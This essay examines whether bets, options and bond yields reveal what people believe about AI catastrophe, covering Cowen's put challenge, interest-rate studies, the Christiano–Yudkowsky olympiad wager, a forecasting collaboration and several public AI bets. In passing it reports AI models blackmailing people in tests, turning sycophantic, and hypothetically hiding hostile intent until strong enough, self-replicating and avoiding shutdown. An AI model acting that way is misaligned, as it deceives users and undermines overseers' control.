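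Cowen answers that nobody needs a ten-year option, because people who expect calamities within ten years and see the evidence piling up can buy some puts now, even if they are unsure of the date. He is right that uncertainty about timing is no obstacle, since a holder can replace one-year puts as they expire, but whether the puts are worth buying depends on the chance of a crash in each year. The put in the example is worth buying every year if that chance is 7%, which amounts to roughly an even chance of a crash within a decade, but not if it is 1%. The forum writer's 10%, spread evenly over 16 years, comes to about 0.6% a year, and at that rate a put would have to return more than 160 times its price to be worth buying.

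A pessimist who waited for clearer signs of trouble would pay more for put options, because other investors would see the same signs. To profit, the pessimist has to be worried earlier than everyone else, but not many years earlier.

### Interest rates and the end of the world

Cowen's challenge is about individuals, but the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in January 2023 that real interest rates reveal what bond investors as a whole expect from AI. If people thought they would probably be dead in ten years, they would have little reason to save, and borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract the few savings left. People who expected to be very rich in ten years would also save less, because they would want to spend some of that wealth today. Fear of extinction and hope of explosive growth should therefore both push real rates up.

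The formula behind this is the Ramsey rule,

*r* = *ρ* + *σg*.

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is the economy's growth rate, and *ρ* is how heavily people discount the future, including for the chance that they won't live to see it. The symbol *σ* now stands for how strongly people prefer steady spending to spending that rises or falls. Chow and colleagues set *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, so growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%. If everyone knew AI would raise growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%. The actual rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and in late 2021 the UK had sold a 50-year bond at −2.4%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or investors were making an enormous mistake, from which anyone who knew better could profit by borrowing or by betting on higher rates.

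The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much extinction risk would raise interest rates, because a yearly chance of death adds directly to *ρ*. If every investor gave extinction a 10% chance over the next decade, ten-year real rates would be about one percentage point higher. A 30% chance would add 3.6 points and a 90% chance 23 points. The ten-year US rate rose by more than 2.5 points between March and December 2022 for reasons unrelated to extinction. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors in general were not close to certain of extinction, but very weak evidence about whether they privately agreed with Hubinger's figure.

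The evidence is mixed on whether people save less when they expect to die sooner. Chow and colleagues cite studies from Malawi, where a new life-extending AIDS treatment led people to save more and spend more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Terminally ill patients, however, barely change their ordinary spending.

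The prospect of disasters that people survive pushes interest rates down, because people save more as a precaution. A pessimist who expects a terrible but survivable decade before extinction would therefore have no clear reason to bet on higher rates, but would have the best reason to buy Cowen's puts.

### Traders who would never collect

Yudkowsky objected in the comments that markets can't transmit this kind of warning. A trader who foresees an event makes money when everyone else recognises it and prices adjust. That happens in a pandemic, and he noted that some people who saw Covid early made large profits on puts. But there is no such moment in a sudden AI takeover. A bond trader who bets on doom will be dead if it comes, and embarrassed and probably fired if it doesn't. Even a trader who knew for certain that everyone would die in 2030 could not profit over the following two years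 unless other traders came to agree in time. Yudkowsky expected the best-informed traders to take time off to be with their families a week before the end, but still not to trade on what they knew.

Others in the discussion added that hedge funds hold long-term bonds for their resale price next month or next year, not for the payment in 30 years. Pension funds do hold them for the final payment, but a manager who sold them because they believed humanity would not need pensions might be breaking the law. The investor Peter Thiel has argued that long booms also remove pessimists from the market, because those who keep betting on disaster run out of money.

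This convincingly explains why prices might not reflect sudden extinction. It doesn't explain why they would fail to reflect explosive growth, since a trader who foresaw that growth would survive to profit from it. One commenter thought the most likely path was a period of faster growth mixed with AI terrorism or war, in which rates would rise and traders could profit before any final catastrophe. If so, low rates in 2022 were evidence against such a period, and pessimists should take them seriously if they expect a long boom first, but not if they expect the boom and the catastrophe to arrive almost together.

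A bet on rising rates might also pay badly even if it succeeded. Another critic calculated that a promised return of 162% over ten years came to about 10% a year, roughly what an ordinary share fund had earned. After allowing for the chance of being wrong, the expected return was only 5% or 6%.

### What bond yields did next

Andrews and Farboodi (2025) have since tested whether news about AI moves long-term rates. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, they tracked the yields on US government bonds around major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields should have risen if investors thought that each release brought either extinction or explosive growth closer.

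Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) interpreted an early version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper, which covered AI releases in 2023 and 2024, as showing that markets don't. The July 2026 version covers 30 releases up to December 2025 and comes closer to showing that they do. The falls were concentrated around releases after which the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, although the data can't show what investors think it will bring.

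In the simplest model, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. An extreme outcome means extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. The second figure is hard to take literally. If the effects were permanent and added up, 30 releases would have cut the estimate by almost 3 points, so investors would have needed to start with one at least that high.

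Yields could fall for several other reasons even if investors expect more growth. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, models an economy in which AI automates most human labour. According to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% but the safe interest rate drops to almost zero. Ordinary households may want safe bonds more when the gains from AI go mostly to people who own risky assets. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Howard Kung and his co-authors address the same puzzle by proposing that faster growth would improve the government's finances and so make its debt safer. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) builds on the same test, but in that line of work yields fell only around the release of closed models and rose around the release of models whose weights anyone can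 download.

Credible models predict both higher and lower interest rates, so it is sensible for a pessimist to decline to bet on them. Cowen has reason to sympathize, since his "Third Law" is that all propositions about real interest rates are wrong.

Andrews and Farboodi also prove that the relative prices of assets that pay on the same date contain no information about sudden extinction, a result that bears on his puts. Suppose a bond is worth $80 and a put is worth $1, and both can pay only on the same future date. If the chance that everyone will be dead by then rises from zero to 10%, and nothing else changes, the bond should fall to $72 and the put to 90 cents, so one bond is still worth 80 puts. A person who thinks extinction is more likely than other investors do therefore gains nothing by swapping one for the other.

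### Betting on one fact

Cowen has long made a similar argument against private wagers on the economy, asking why anyone with such foresight doesn't own a successful hedge fund. Caplan, on Econlib (2021), calls this Cowen's "nuclear option" and replies that it tests the wrong thing. Suppose Caplan predicts that unemployment will fall to 4% within a year. Cowen would tell him to put everything he has into shares. But if other investors already expect 4%, share prices already reflect it, and Caplan's forecast gives him no advantage in the market. He can still profit by betting against a colleague who expects 6%, because he only has to be right about unemployment, not about everything else that moves the stock market.

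One reader objected that a person who only agrees with the market has no special insight and has merely found a sucker. That is a fair complaint if the aim is to find the best forecaster, but it matters much less if the aim is to test whether someone means what they say. If a pessimist and the options market both put the yearly chance of a visible AI crash at 5%, the pessimist has no reason to buy a put, and an observer learns nothing about their sincerity when they don't.

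An investor who knows for certain that an event will happen may still not know what to buy. Another of Caplan's readers asked what anyone could have done in the stock market if they had known for certain, two weeks early, that the Democrats would win the Georgia Senate runoffs of January 2021. Yudkowsky made the same point about pandemics. Someone who had foreseen Covid could reasonably have expected turbulence, and put options paid off. But few people would have predicted a crash followed by an even steeper recovery, and a confident bet on interest rates could easily have lost money.

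A direct bet need not depend on share prices. In Remmelt and Marcus, *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt stakes $5,000 to win $25,000 if the AI market crashes by the end of 2026, so he breaks even if the probability of a crash is 16.7%. He wins if at least two of three revenue figures fall below a set level: OpenAI's annual revenue, Anthropic's annual revenue, and Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue. He doesn't have to guess when share prices will react, but he could lose in a year when AI shares halved if customers kept paying for the products.

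Cowen's puts have the practical advantage that anyone with a brokerage account can buy them, whereas Caplan waited nine years for a second pessimist. But Caplan's bet with Colbourn depends on whether the world has ended by 2030, so neither has to predict what the stock market would do beforehand.

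## When both sides expect the same near future

With a direct bet, neither side has to guess what share prices will do, but they still need an event that they disagree about and can observe. Pessimists often say they have no such event to offer a moderate, because the two sides disagree only about what happens once AI surpasses humans. Until then, both expect AI to keep improving, companies to have accidents and governments to argue about rules. If they are right, a pessimist can sincerely turn down every bet that ends before AI surpasses humans.

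Here are two people with invented beliefs:

| Event | Pessimist | Moderate |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do most office jobs before 2030 | 50% | 50% |
| An AI-assisted cyberattack does $100 billion of damage before 2030 | 30% | 30% |
| The US and China agree to limit frontier AI before 2030 | 10% | 10% |
| AI catastrophe between 2030 and the end of 2040 | 90% | 5% |

Assume that they also agree about everything else that could happen before 2030. If the pessimist has a credence of *p* in an event, the moderate has a credence of *q*, and the pessimist stakes *s* to win *w*, their expected gains add up to

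(*p* − *q*)(*s* + *w*).

When *p* and *q* are equal, the two sides' expected gains add up to zero, so one can expect to gain only if the other expects to lose. If the pessimist staked $20 to win $80 on the cyberattack, they would expect to gain $10 and the moderate would expect to lose $10, so the moderate should refuse. At $30 against $70, neither expects to gain anything. Both sides can expect to gain from a bet only in the last row.

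An onlooker can't learn which of them to trust by watching the 2020s either. Whatever happens, both will have given it the same probability, so neither will have forecast better.

But their agreement rules out only bets that end before 2030. Suppose the moderate pays $100 at the end of 2026 and the pessimist repays a larger sum at the end of 2040 if there has been no catastrophe. At a real interest rate of 3%, the $100 would grow to $151 by then. The moderate should want at least $159, to allow for a 5% chance of getting nothing, and the pessimist should be willing to promise up to about $1,500. The pessimist may have other reasons to refuse, such as the difficulty of guaranteeing a debt for 14 years.

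The excuse also works only against opponents who expect the same near future. A pessimist who expects AI to do most office jobs by 2030 has plenty to bet on with a sceptic who thinks the technology is overrated.

### The charge that nobody can test the theory

Critics find the lack of near-term disagreement suspicious. A commenter on LessWrong made this complaint about MIRI, which the commenter understood to put the chance of doom above 99%. The commenter said that MIRI bases this estimate on insights into intelligence that it finds hard to communicate, yet makes no unusual predictions about AI before the catastrophe. If a forecaster warned of an asteroid, we would want to know where in the sky to look before moving underground. Similarly, someone who understands the causes of doom well enough to be that sure should be able to say something distinctive about the systems we already have.

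Some arithmetic supports the complaint. A person who starts out 50% confident of doom needs evidence favouring it by 99 to 1 to reach 99%, and a person who starts at 1% needs evidence of about 9,800 to 1. Scientists usually get evidence that strong by making risky predictions that come true. An outsider can fairly ask a pessimist who has made no such predictions where else the evidence came from.

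The AI start-up Mechanize, which has an obvious interest in the answer, makes a similar charge against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. The forum user S.K. reposted Mechanize's essay with objections between the paragraphs. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that present training methods will give AI systems goals that nobody intended. Companies already use those methods every day, so Mechanize asks for evidence from today's models, not for a murderous superintelligence. If the theory has no testable consequences for those models, Mechanize argues, it is "functionally unfalsifiable".

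Yudkowsky and Soares cite behaviour in today's models as signs of alien drives. Their examples include Anthropic's Claude blackmailing people in tests, ChatGPT becoming extremely sycophantic after an update, and xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Mechanize answers that blackmail, flattery and antisemitism are recognisably human. S.K. replies that some chatbots are also obsessed with spirals, which is harder to call human. Nobody seems to have agreed beforehand which behaviours would count as alien, so each side could fit the cases to its own theory afterwards. To negotiate a bet, they would have had to agree on this first.

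The book also explains why a dangerous AI might look harmless for years. Until it is strong enough to defeat humanity, it has no good reason to try. S.K. makes the same point about current models, which S.K. thinks could not take over or survive without people. If so, we learn very little from a year without an attempted takeover.

Mechanize doubts that AI will jump from too weak to resist us to too strong to stop. It expects a period in between when AI systems are like Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't conquer the world, and it expects engineers to find and fix problems during it. This period is a more promising subject for a bet. Pessimists who expect it to last for years should have some view about how AI systems will behave in that time. Those who expect it to last for days can bet that it will be short, although if they are right, they might not have long to use their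 winnings.

### Predicting the end but not the path

Yudkowsky's defenders reply that an eventual outcome can be easier to predict than the steps leading to it. Someone who knew physics could have predicted that people would one day send a probe to the Moon, but not when, or what rockets would be able to do in five years. They say he has never claimed to know what AI will look like next year.

It is coherent to be confident about an outcome without being able to predict the path to it. An actuary can be almost certain that a 30-year-old will be dead in 100 years while having little idea what will happen to them next year. But the actuary has records of millions of earlier deaths, and a physicist has laws that have already passed tests on planets and cannonballs. Neither needs to predict the path because their theories have succeeded elsewhere. Pessimists about AI can point to some analogies,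 such as humans driving less intelligent species to extinction, but they have no comparable record for machines more capable than people. Being unable to predict the path explains why a sincere pessimist might have nothing to bet on before 2030, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to be 99% sure of catastrophe.

Another LessWrong commenter objected that if pessimists and moderates expect the same things, then moderates haven't made any distinctive predictions either. Pessimists have made predictions that can be tested against those of people who thought human-level AI was impossible in our lifetimes, but not against those of people who agreed it was coming and expected it to turn out well. A moderate who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% is 95% sure that there won't be one, and needs an argument for that too. The critic answered that we should start out doubting any new prophecy of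 doom because so many have failed. That is a reasonable starting point, but the dispute then becomes about how much weight to give past prophecies, which no bet on the 2020s will settle.

Pessimists who say the path is unpredictable still have one thing to bet on. If someone else thinks they can predict it, a pessimist should be willing to bet that more of that person's predictions will be wrong than the person expects.

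### Christiano and Yudkowsky look for a bet

In late 2021, Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano held a long series of discussions about AI progress. Christiano expected progress to be fairly smooth, while Yudkowsky expected it to become more erratic as AI approached and passed human ability. Yudkowsky proposed that Christiano list a range of concrete predictions, so that Yudkowsky could bet against the whole collection even where he had no competing forecast of his own.

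Suppose Christiano had made ten predictions and given each a 90% chance, while Yudkowsky gave each 80% because he expected more surprises. Yudkowsky could have staked $15 to win $85 on the failure of each one. Each man would have expected to gain $5 per prediction, or $50 in total. According to one of Yudkowsky's defenders, Christiano never supplied much of a list. A critic thought the proposal let Yudkowsky judge Christiano's forecasts against a standard that existed only in Yudkowsky's head. That objection would be fair to an informal comparison but not to this kind of bet, because Yudkowsky would also have had to accept odds.

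Christiano was keen to bet on almost anything, partly because he was tired of hearing Yudkowsky say that reality surprises people like Christiano. Yudkowsky was more interested in working out how each of them saw the world. They still spent many hours looking for a bet.

In one transcript, by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, a question from MIRI's Rob Bensinger helps explain why it was so hard to find a bet. He imagined an undiscovered algorithm that could do science as well as a person without huge amounts of computing power. Two people could disagree about whether such an algorithm exists, which is a matter of fact, and still expect the same things until somebody found it.

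Yudkowsky named several events that he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own: ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, a company spending $10 trillion to train one AI model, and the world economy doubling within four years before the world ended. Christiano did not expect many $10 million programmers either, and he thought nobody would spend $10 trillion on a model until after the main danger from AI had arrived. He was happy to bet on fast growth. But Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet before 2045 unless the end was too close for four years of growth to come first, in which case he would collect just before everyone died. Christiano found this unsatisfying and suggested milder versions of the other claims, such as someone spending $1 billion to train a model.

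They eventually settled on a mathematics competition. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (February 2022) gives their forecasts for whether an AI would win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual six-problem contest for school students. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. No money was at stake, but the winner would get "epistemic credit", meaning that people should give his views somewhat more weight.

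### One bit for Yudkowsky

They measured the credit in *bits*. One bit means that a forecaster gave the actual outcome twice the probability that the other did. Treating the forecasts as exactly 8% and 16%, Yudkowsky would score

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit

if an AI won gold. If none did, Christiano would score

log₂(0.92 / 0.84) = 0.13 bits.

Christiano would have needed to win about eight bets like this to make up for losing one. That was fair, because both men expected him to win. Each man could expect to gain on average by his own forecast, Christiano about 0.04 bits and Yudkowsky 0.05. Christiano invited Yudkowsky to name a figure above 16% beforehand if he wanted more credit for being right, since he would then also lose more if he was wrong.

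In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold level at the International Math Olympiad by solving five of the six problems. *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market on the wager, resolved yes after Christiano confirmed the result. The two men had worded the deadline differently, but the result met both versions.

Christiano did better with a separate prediction. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and wrote a rule for choosing that problem. It was usually problem 6, but problem 3 would replace it if, for example, problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. Google DeepMind's systems solved problem 6 in 2024, but under his rule the hardest problem that year was problem 3, which they failed to solve. In 2025 it was problem 6, the only one the gold-level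 systems missed. Yudkowsky had never given a number for this question, so Christiano won nothing from the prediction.

The gold medal was good evidence that AI was progressing faster than Christiano had expected. Before the result, he had written on the market's page that public progress in mathematics was already near the 90th percentile of his expectations. Other forecasters did no better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), a follow-up to its 2022 tournament, reports that superforecasters had given gold by then a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Yudkowsky's 16% was also too low, but closer.

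It is less clear that Yudkowsky's theory of AI deserves the credit. One reader of the original post believed that most people working in deep learning would have given a probability above 16%, whatever they thought about doom. Christiano said this possibility made him uneasy about the bet, and that he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the more unusual view. Part of Christiano's error had nothing to do with AI. He first thought gold by 2025 was out of reach, then raised his estimate within a week after looking at old problems and medal thresholds. He thinks he overestimated the difficulty of a task he knew well, and that Yudkowsky naturally picked the claim he disagreed with most. This kind of adverse selection makes people wary of bets in general.

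Christiano had said in advance that if he lost, he might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a *hard takeoff*, in which AI abilities increase extremely fast, from 30% to 50%. He would change his mind less if an AI won gold without solving the hardest problems, which is what happened. A hard takeoff would give people less time to correct mistakes, but he gave no figure for how much these changes would affect his estimate of the chance of catastrophe. He also thought the wager provided little evidence about the deep facts of intelligence, because he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems.

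How much the result should change an onlooker's estimate of catastrophe depends on how far success at predicting the olympiad carries over to predicting catastrophe. Suppose an onlooker gave equal weight to a pessimist who put the chance of catastrophe at 90% and a moderate who put it at 20%, for an estimate of 55%. If the pessimist won one bit and the onlooker doubled the pessimist's weight, the estimate would rise to 67%. Christiano first suggested doubling, but withdrew the suggestion because neither man had thought very carefully about the olympiad. One reader proposed multiplying the winner's weight by 1.05, which would raise the estimate only to about 56%. The smaller change is more sensible, since an AI can be very good at competition mathematics whether or not it wants to harm anyone.

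### Twenty-two people look for a crux

The Forecasting Research Institute searched much more systematically for near-term disagreements in April and May 2023, in a project described in its report *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024). The institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 whom it called skeptics. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The concerned group were mainly AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field well, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. Some of the skeptics were really moderates, and one said that a 1% risk would be high.

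For eight weeks, the skeptics and the concerned participants read background material, argued on a private forum and held video calls in which each person had to summarise the other's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Their main task was to find *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. Most of these answers were due by 2030. The institute defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so it did not count a permanent loss of human control that left civilisation standing.

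Neither group's median estimate moved much. The skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason the groups disagreed, since both could summarise each other's arguments well.

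A good crux could have brought the two sides together. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, and Bob, who puts it at 40%. Both think catastrophe is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and very unlikely otherwise. Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. They could bet on growth, and the outcome would settle nearly all of their disagreement about catastrophe.

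The participants suggested about 250 cruxes and made forecasts on a few dozen, but found nothing like this. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would conclude by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to an expected 21.5, or by about 5%.

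That does not mean they expected the same near future. The table gives the median forecasts on some of the questions, with each group's estimate of the probability of catastrophe if the answer is yes and if it is no.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: skeptics | Catastrophe if yes / no: concerned | Catastrophe if yes / no: skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gather resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
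| US law requires testing before release | 80% | 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% / 24% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of catastrophe | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the rows need not be consistent with each other as one person's beliefs should be. Many come from forecasts on which people spent only ten minutes. On the question about evaluators, the concerned group's median fell from 40% in a ten-minute version to 25% when participants spent about an hour.

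Even so, the two groups had plenty to bet on. If a concerned participant had bet $100 against a skeptic's $900 on the evaluators' finding, the concerned participant would have expected to gain $150 and the skeptic $90, so neither could have declined on the ground that they agreed about the near term. A bet on the testing law would have been even more attractive, but both groups said the answer would not change their estimates of catastrophe. An accepted solution to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would have cut the concerned group's estimate to 2%, but both groups gave such a solution a 5% chance, so they had no reason to bet on it.

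The concerned group's answers also weaken the charge that nobody can test pessimists' beliefs. Its members named events that would make them far less worried and estimated how likely those events were. But their median probability of catastrophe was 20% to 25%, so their answers don't show that anyone can test the beliefs of a pessimist who claims to be 99% sure.

The skeptics' estimates were unlikely to move much. Someone who puts catastrophe at 0.1% can't expect more than a 10% chance of later raising that to 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. Most of the disagreement also concerned a later period. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all economically important thinking by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. A combination of cruxes might have explained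 more of the gap, but Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask how the estimates would change if several came true together.

Most of these questions won't be resolved until 2030, but the institute's earlier tournament gives some idea of how informative the answers will be. By September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of that tournament's 172 questions. On four measures of AI progress, including the olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual results an average chance of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for domain experts. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as clean energy and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. People's accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk. Winning a bet about AI in 2028 will show some skill at near-term AI forecasting, but so far there is little evidence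 that people with this skill are better judges of whether AI will kill everyone.

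## Writing a question that captures the disagreement

Two people who expect different futures still need a question to bet on. They have to choose a *proxy*, something measurable that stands in for their disagreement, then a threshold, a deadline, a source of data or a judge, and rules for odd cases. These choices are the bet's resolution criteria. Each choice narrows the original claim, so a person can sincerely believe the claim and still reject the bet.

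*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out unusually careful criteria. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 on very fast growth in the US economy, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. At those odds, each side breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20%. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real GDP per person is at least 15% higher than its peak as of a year earlier.

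| Choice | What they agreed | How someone could be right about AI and still lose |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Real US GDP per person | The boom happens mostly in other countries |
| Threshold | 15% within a year | Growth runs at 14% a year for seven years and makes Americans two and a half times as rich |
| Deadline | End of 2033 | The boom starts in 2035 |
| Source | Official estimates from the Bureau of Economic Analysis | The figure passes 15% only in a revision that comes out after the bet has settled |
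| Odd cases | Recovery from a recession does not count | Output falls 10%, then AI raises it 20% in the final year, which leaves it only 8% above the old peak |

Together, a few conditions can greatly lower the probability that a bet's terms will be met. Suppose someone is 60% sure that AI will eventually cause explosive growth. If it does, they see an 80% chance that the growth will show up in US GDP, then a 50% chance that it will pass 15% in one year, and then a 50% chance that this will happen by 2033. Multiplying these figures gives a 12% chance that all four conditions will be met. This person should refuse MacAskill's side of the bet and could sensibly take Moll's.

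Alexander may be in a similar position. In the most likely scenario he described to Astral Codex Ten readers in June, GDP shoots up in the late 2030s and early 2040s, too late for MacAskill to collect. A pessimist who expects AI to take over before it has transformed the economy has no reason to take MacAskill's side of the bet either.

### Feast or famine

Caplan made a longer bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically, but is unsure whether the change will be very good or very bad. Caplan expects AI to take decades to have its full effect, as electricity did. Under the terms in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if the world's real output in any year through 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise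 Caplan wins $1,000. Both sums rise with inflation, and Karnofsky breaks even if his chance of winning is 16.7%.

World output would have to grow by 7.2% a year to quadruple in 20 years. At a steady 3%, it would not double. If growth stayed at 3% until 2034, it would then have to average 11.5% for the next ten years. Karnofsky believes he would have lost this bet in every earlier 20-year period, so he is very unlikely to win through ordinary growth. The lower threshold is a less reliable test of AI's effect, because the terms do not require AI to be the cause, and he would also win if a nuclear war halved world output.

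The bet counts output "conceptually, as opposed to officially". Caplan has promised to include factories that AI systems build in space, even if statisticians ignore them because no human buys or sells what they make. Karnofsky gives the example of AI systems with unintended goals that produce huge amounts for their own purposes, without enriching or attacking humans. That could well be a permanent loss of human control, and it might not show up in official GDP at all.

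Under the terms, Caplan then has to estimate production that no agency records, even though he would owe the $5,000 if he lost. Karnofsky is at less risk than this suggests, because Caplan only has to find it *plausible* that output crossed a threshold. An honest judge would concede even if he thought output had probably fallen a little short. Caplan says he is humbled by the trust. The arrangement suits two people who respect each other but would be foolish between strangers.

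The bet's terms weaken it as a test of pessimism more than its judge does, because Karnofsky's side wins if there is either a collapse or a boom. Someone who gives collapse a 20% chance and a boom no chance should be happy to take his side, and so should someone who believes the reverse. This suits Karnofsky, who is undecided between the two, but it means you can't tell from his stake how worried he is.

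A sharp threshold will sometimes reward the person who was wrong about the substance. One of Caplan's readers imagined output reaching only 3.99 times the 2024 level, and compared this to Caplan's bet that no large member would leave the European Union before 2020. The United Kingdom left on 31 January 2020, a month too late to count.

### Five pictures

Alexander's bet on AI art had a much narrower subject and still caused three years of argument. In June 2022, image models were bad at *compositionality*, putting the parts of a picture together as instructed. If someone asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, the astronaut might get the lipstick. Alexander expected this to improve soon. A reader called Vitor thought truly solving it might be as hard as building human-level AI, and they bet $100.

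Alexander reprints the terms in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. On 1 June 2025, the bettors would give the best available model five prompts, and it would make ten pictures for each. One prompt called for a stained glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven that sits on her shoulder and holds a key. Alexander would win if the model got every detail right in at least one picture for at least three of the five prompts. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, would settle any disagreement.

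After three months, Alexander announced that he had won. He thought Google's Imagen had got three of the pictures right, but many readers disagreed. Edwin Chen of the data-labelling company Surge then asked his professional graders, who passed only one. The bell on the llama's tail wasn't clearly a bell, and the red basketball looked orange. In January 2024 the same team gave DALL-E 3 two out of five. That enraged traders on a prediction market, who had put the chance of a win by the end of 2023 at 62%. In December 2024 *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave Google's newer model four out of five. Alexander thought it deserved three when he looked back after the bet had ended. He had tried to get a ruling from Chen but could not reach him.

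On the final day, OpenAI's GPT-4o got all five right at the first attempt. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, although he had to attribute the basketball's colour to the picture's yellow tint.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts that Alexander won the bet but denies that AI has mastered compositionality. He accuses Alexander of a *motte and bailey*, the tactic of proving a modest claim and then taking credit for a bold one. GPT-4o failed four times in a row to draw a line of characters that included a one-armed person and a three-headed bear. Marcus adds that the five prompts had been public for three years, so they could have been in the training data.

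The terms were too weak to show mastery. A model that drew each scene wrong four times out of five would still have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting at least one of ten pictures right, and so about a 99% chance of passing at least three of the five prompts. GPT-4o did much better than the bet required, but Alexander would also have won with a much worse model.

In *Open Thread 390*, Alexander says Marcus accused him of attacking a straw man. He replies that his post had already shown GPT-4o failing on a harder prompt, and that it succeeds on new prompts about as hard as the original five. Its success on the new prompts is a good answer to the worry about training data, but it doesn't justify the word "mastered". Alexander has the better case on the straw man, because Vitor was a real opponent who made the prediction and accepted the five prompts. Marcus held a different view, thought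 at the time that the bet was stupid and never took part in it, so he didn't lose when Vitor did.

Marcus offered Alexander a new bet that clear failures will still be easy to find at the end of 2027, but he doesn't say how many failures would count or how long someone could spend looking for them. A critic who tries 500 prompts and publishes the six worst results can make a very good model look hopeless. To fix this, each side could write 50 prompts and give them to a third person, who would open them on the last day. Companies then couldn't train on the prompts, and neither side could pick them after seeing the results.

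Vitor conceded but complained about how Alexander had behaved. Some early models would not draw humans, so Alexander had allowed robots instead. He wrote in his victory post that the two had agreed to a change like this, but later admitted that he had changed the terms without consulting Vitor. He had also declared victory, retracted the claim and declared victory again without asking Vitor. Alexander apologised.

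### Seventeen ways to lose

In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer offered to bet Alexander $5,000 that AI would not meaningfully disrupt the economy within three years. In a passage quoted in Kling's *AI and the Economy*, deBoer says he chose economic statistics because terms like AGI and "the Singularity" are so vague that people can keep changing the criteria forever.

Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, a play-money prediction market, reproduces his 17 conditions. DeBoer would win only if every one of them held on 14 February 2029. Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"* has traders' estimates for each condition separately. Here are seven of them:

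| Condition for deBoer to win | Chance that it holds |
|---|---|
| Median real wage in computing and mathematical jobs is down by no more than 60% | 92% |
| Unemployment is 18% or lower | 89% |
| The S&P 500 share index is no more than 60% lower or 225% higher | 87% |
| Employment in professional and business services is down by no more than 35% | 87% |
| Real GDP is no more than 30% lower or 35% higher | 86% |
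| Productivity grows by no more than 8% in any year and 20% over the three years | 78% |
| No official occupational category loses half its jobs | 71% |

If the 17 conditions were independent, deBoer's chance of winning would be the product of their estimated probabilities, which is 8%. Because he needs all of them to hold, his chance can't be above 71%, the estimate for the least likely condition. Traders put it at 61%, so they must expect the conditions to hold or fail largely together. If the traders' estimate is right, Alexander would have lost $1,100 on average by taking the bet at even money.

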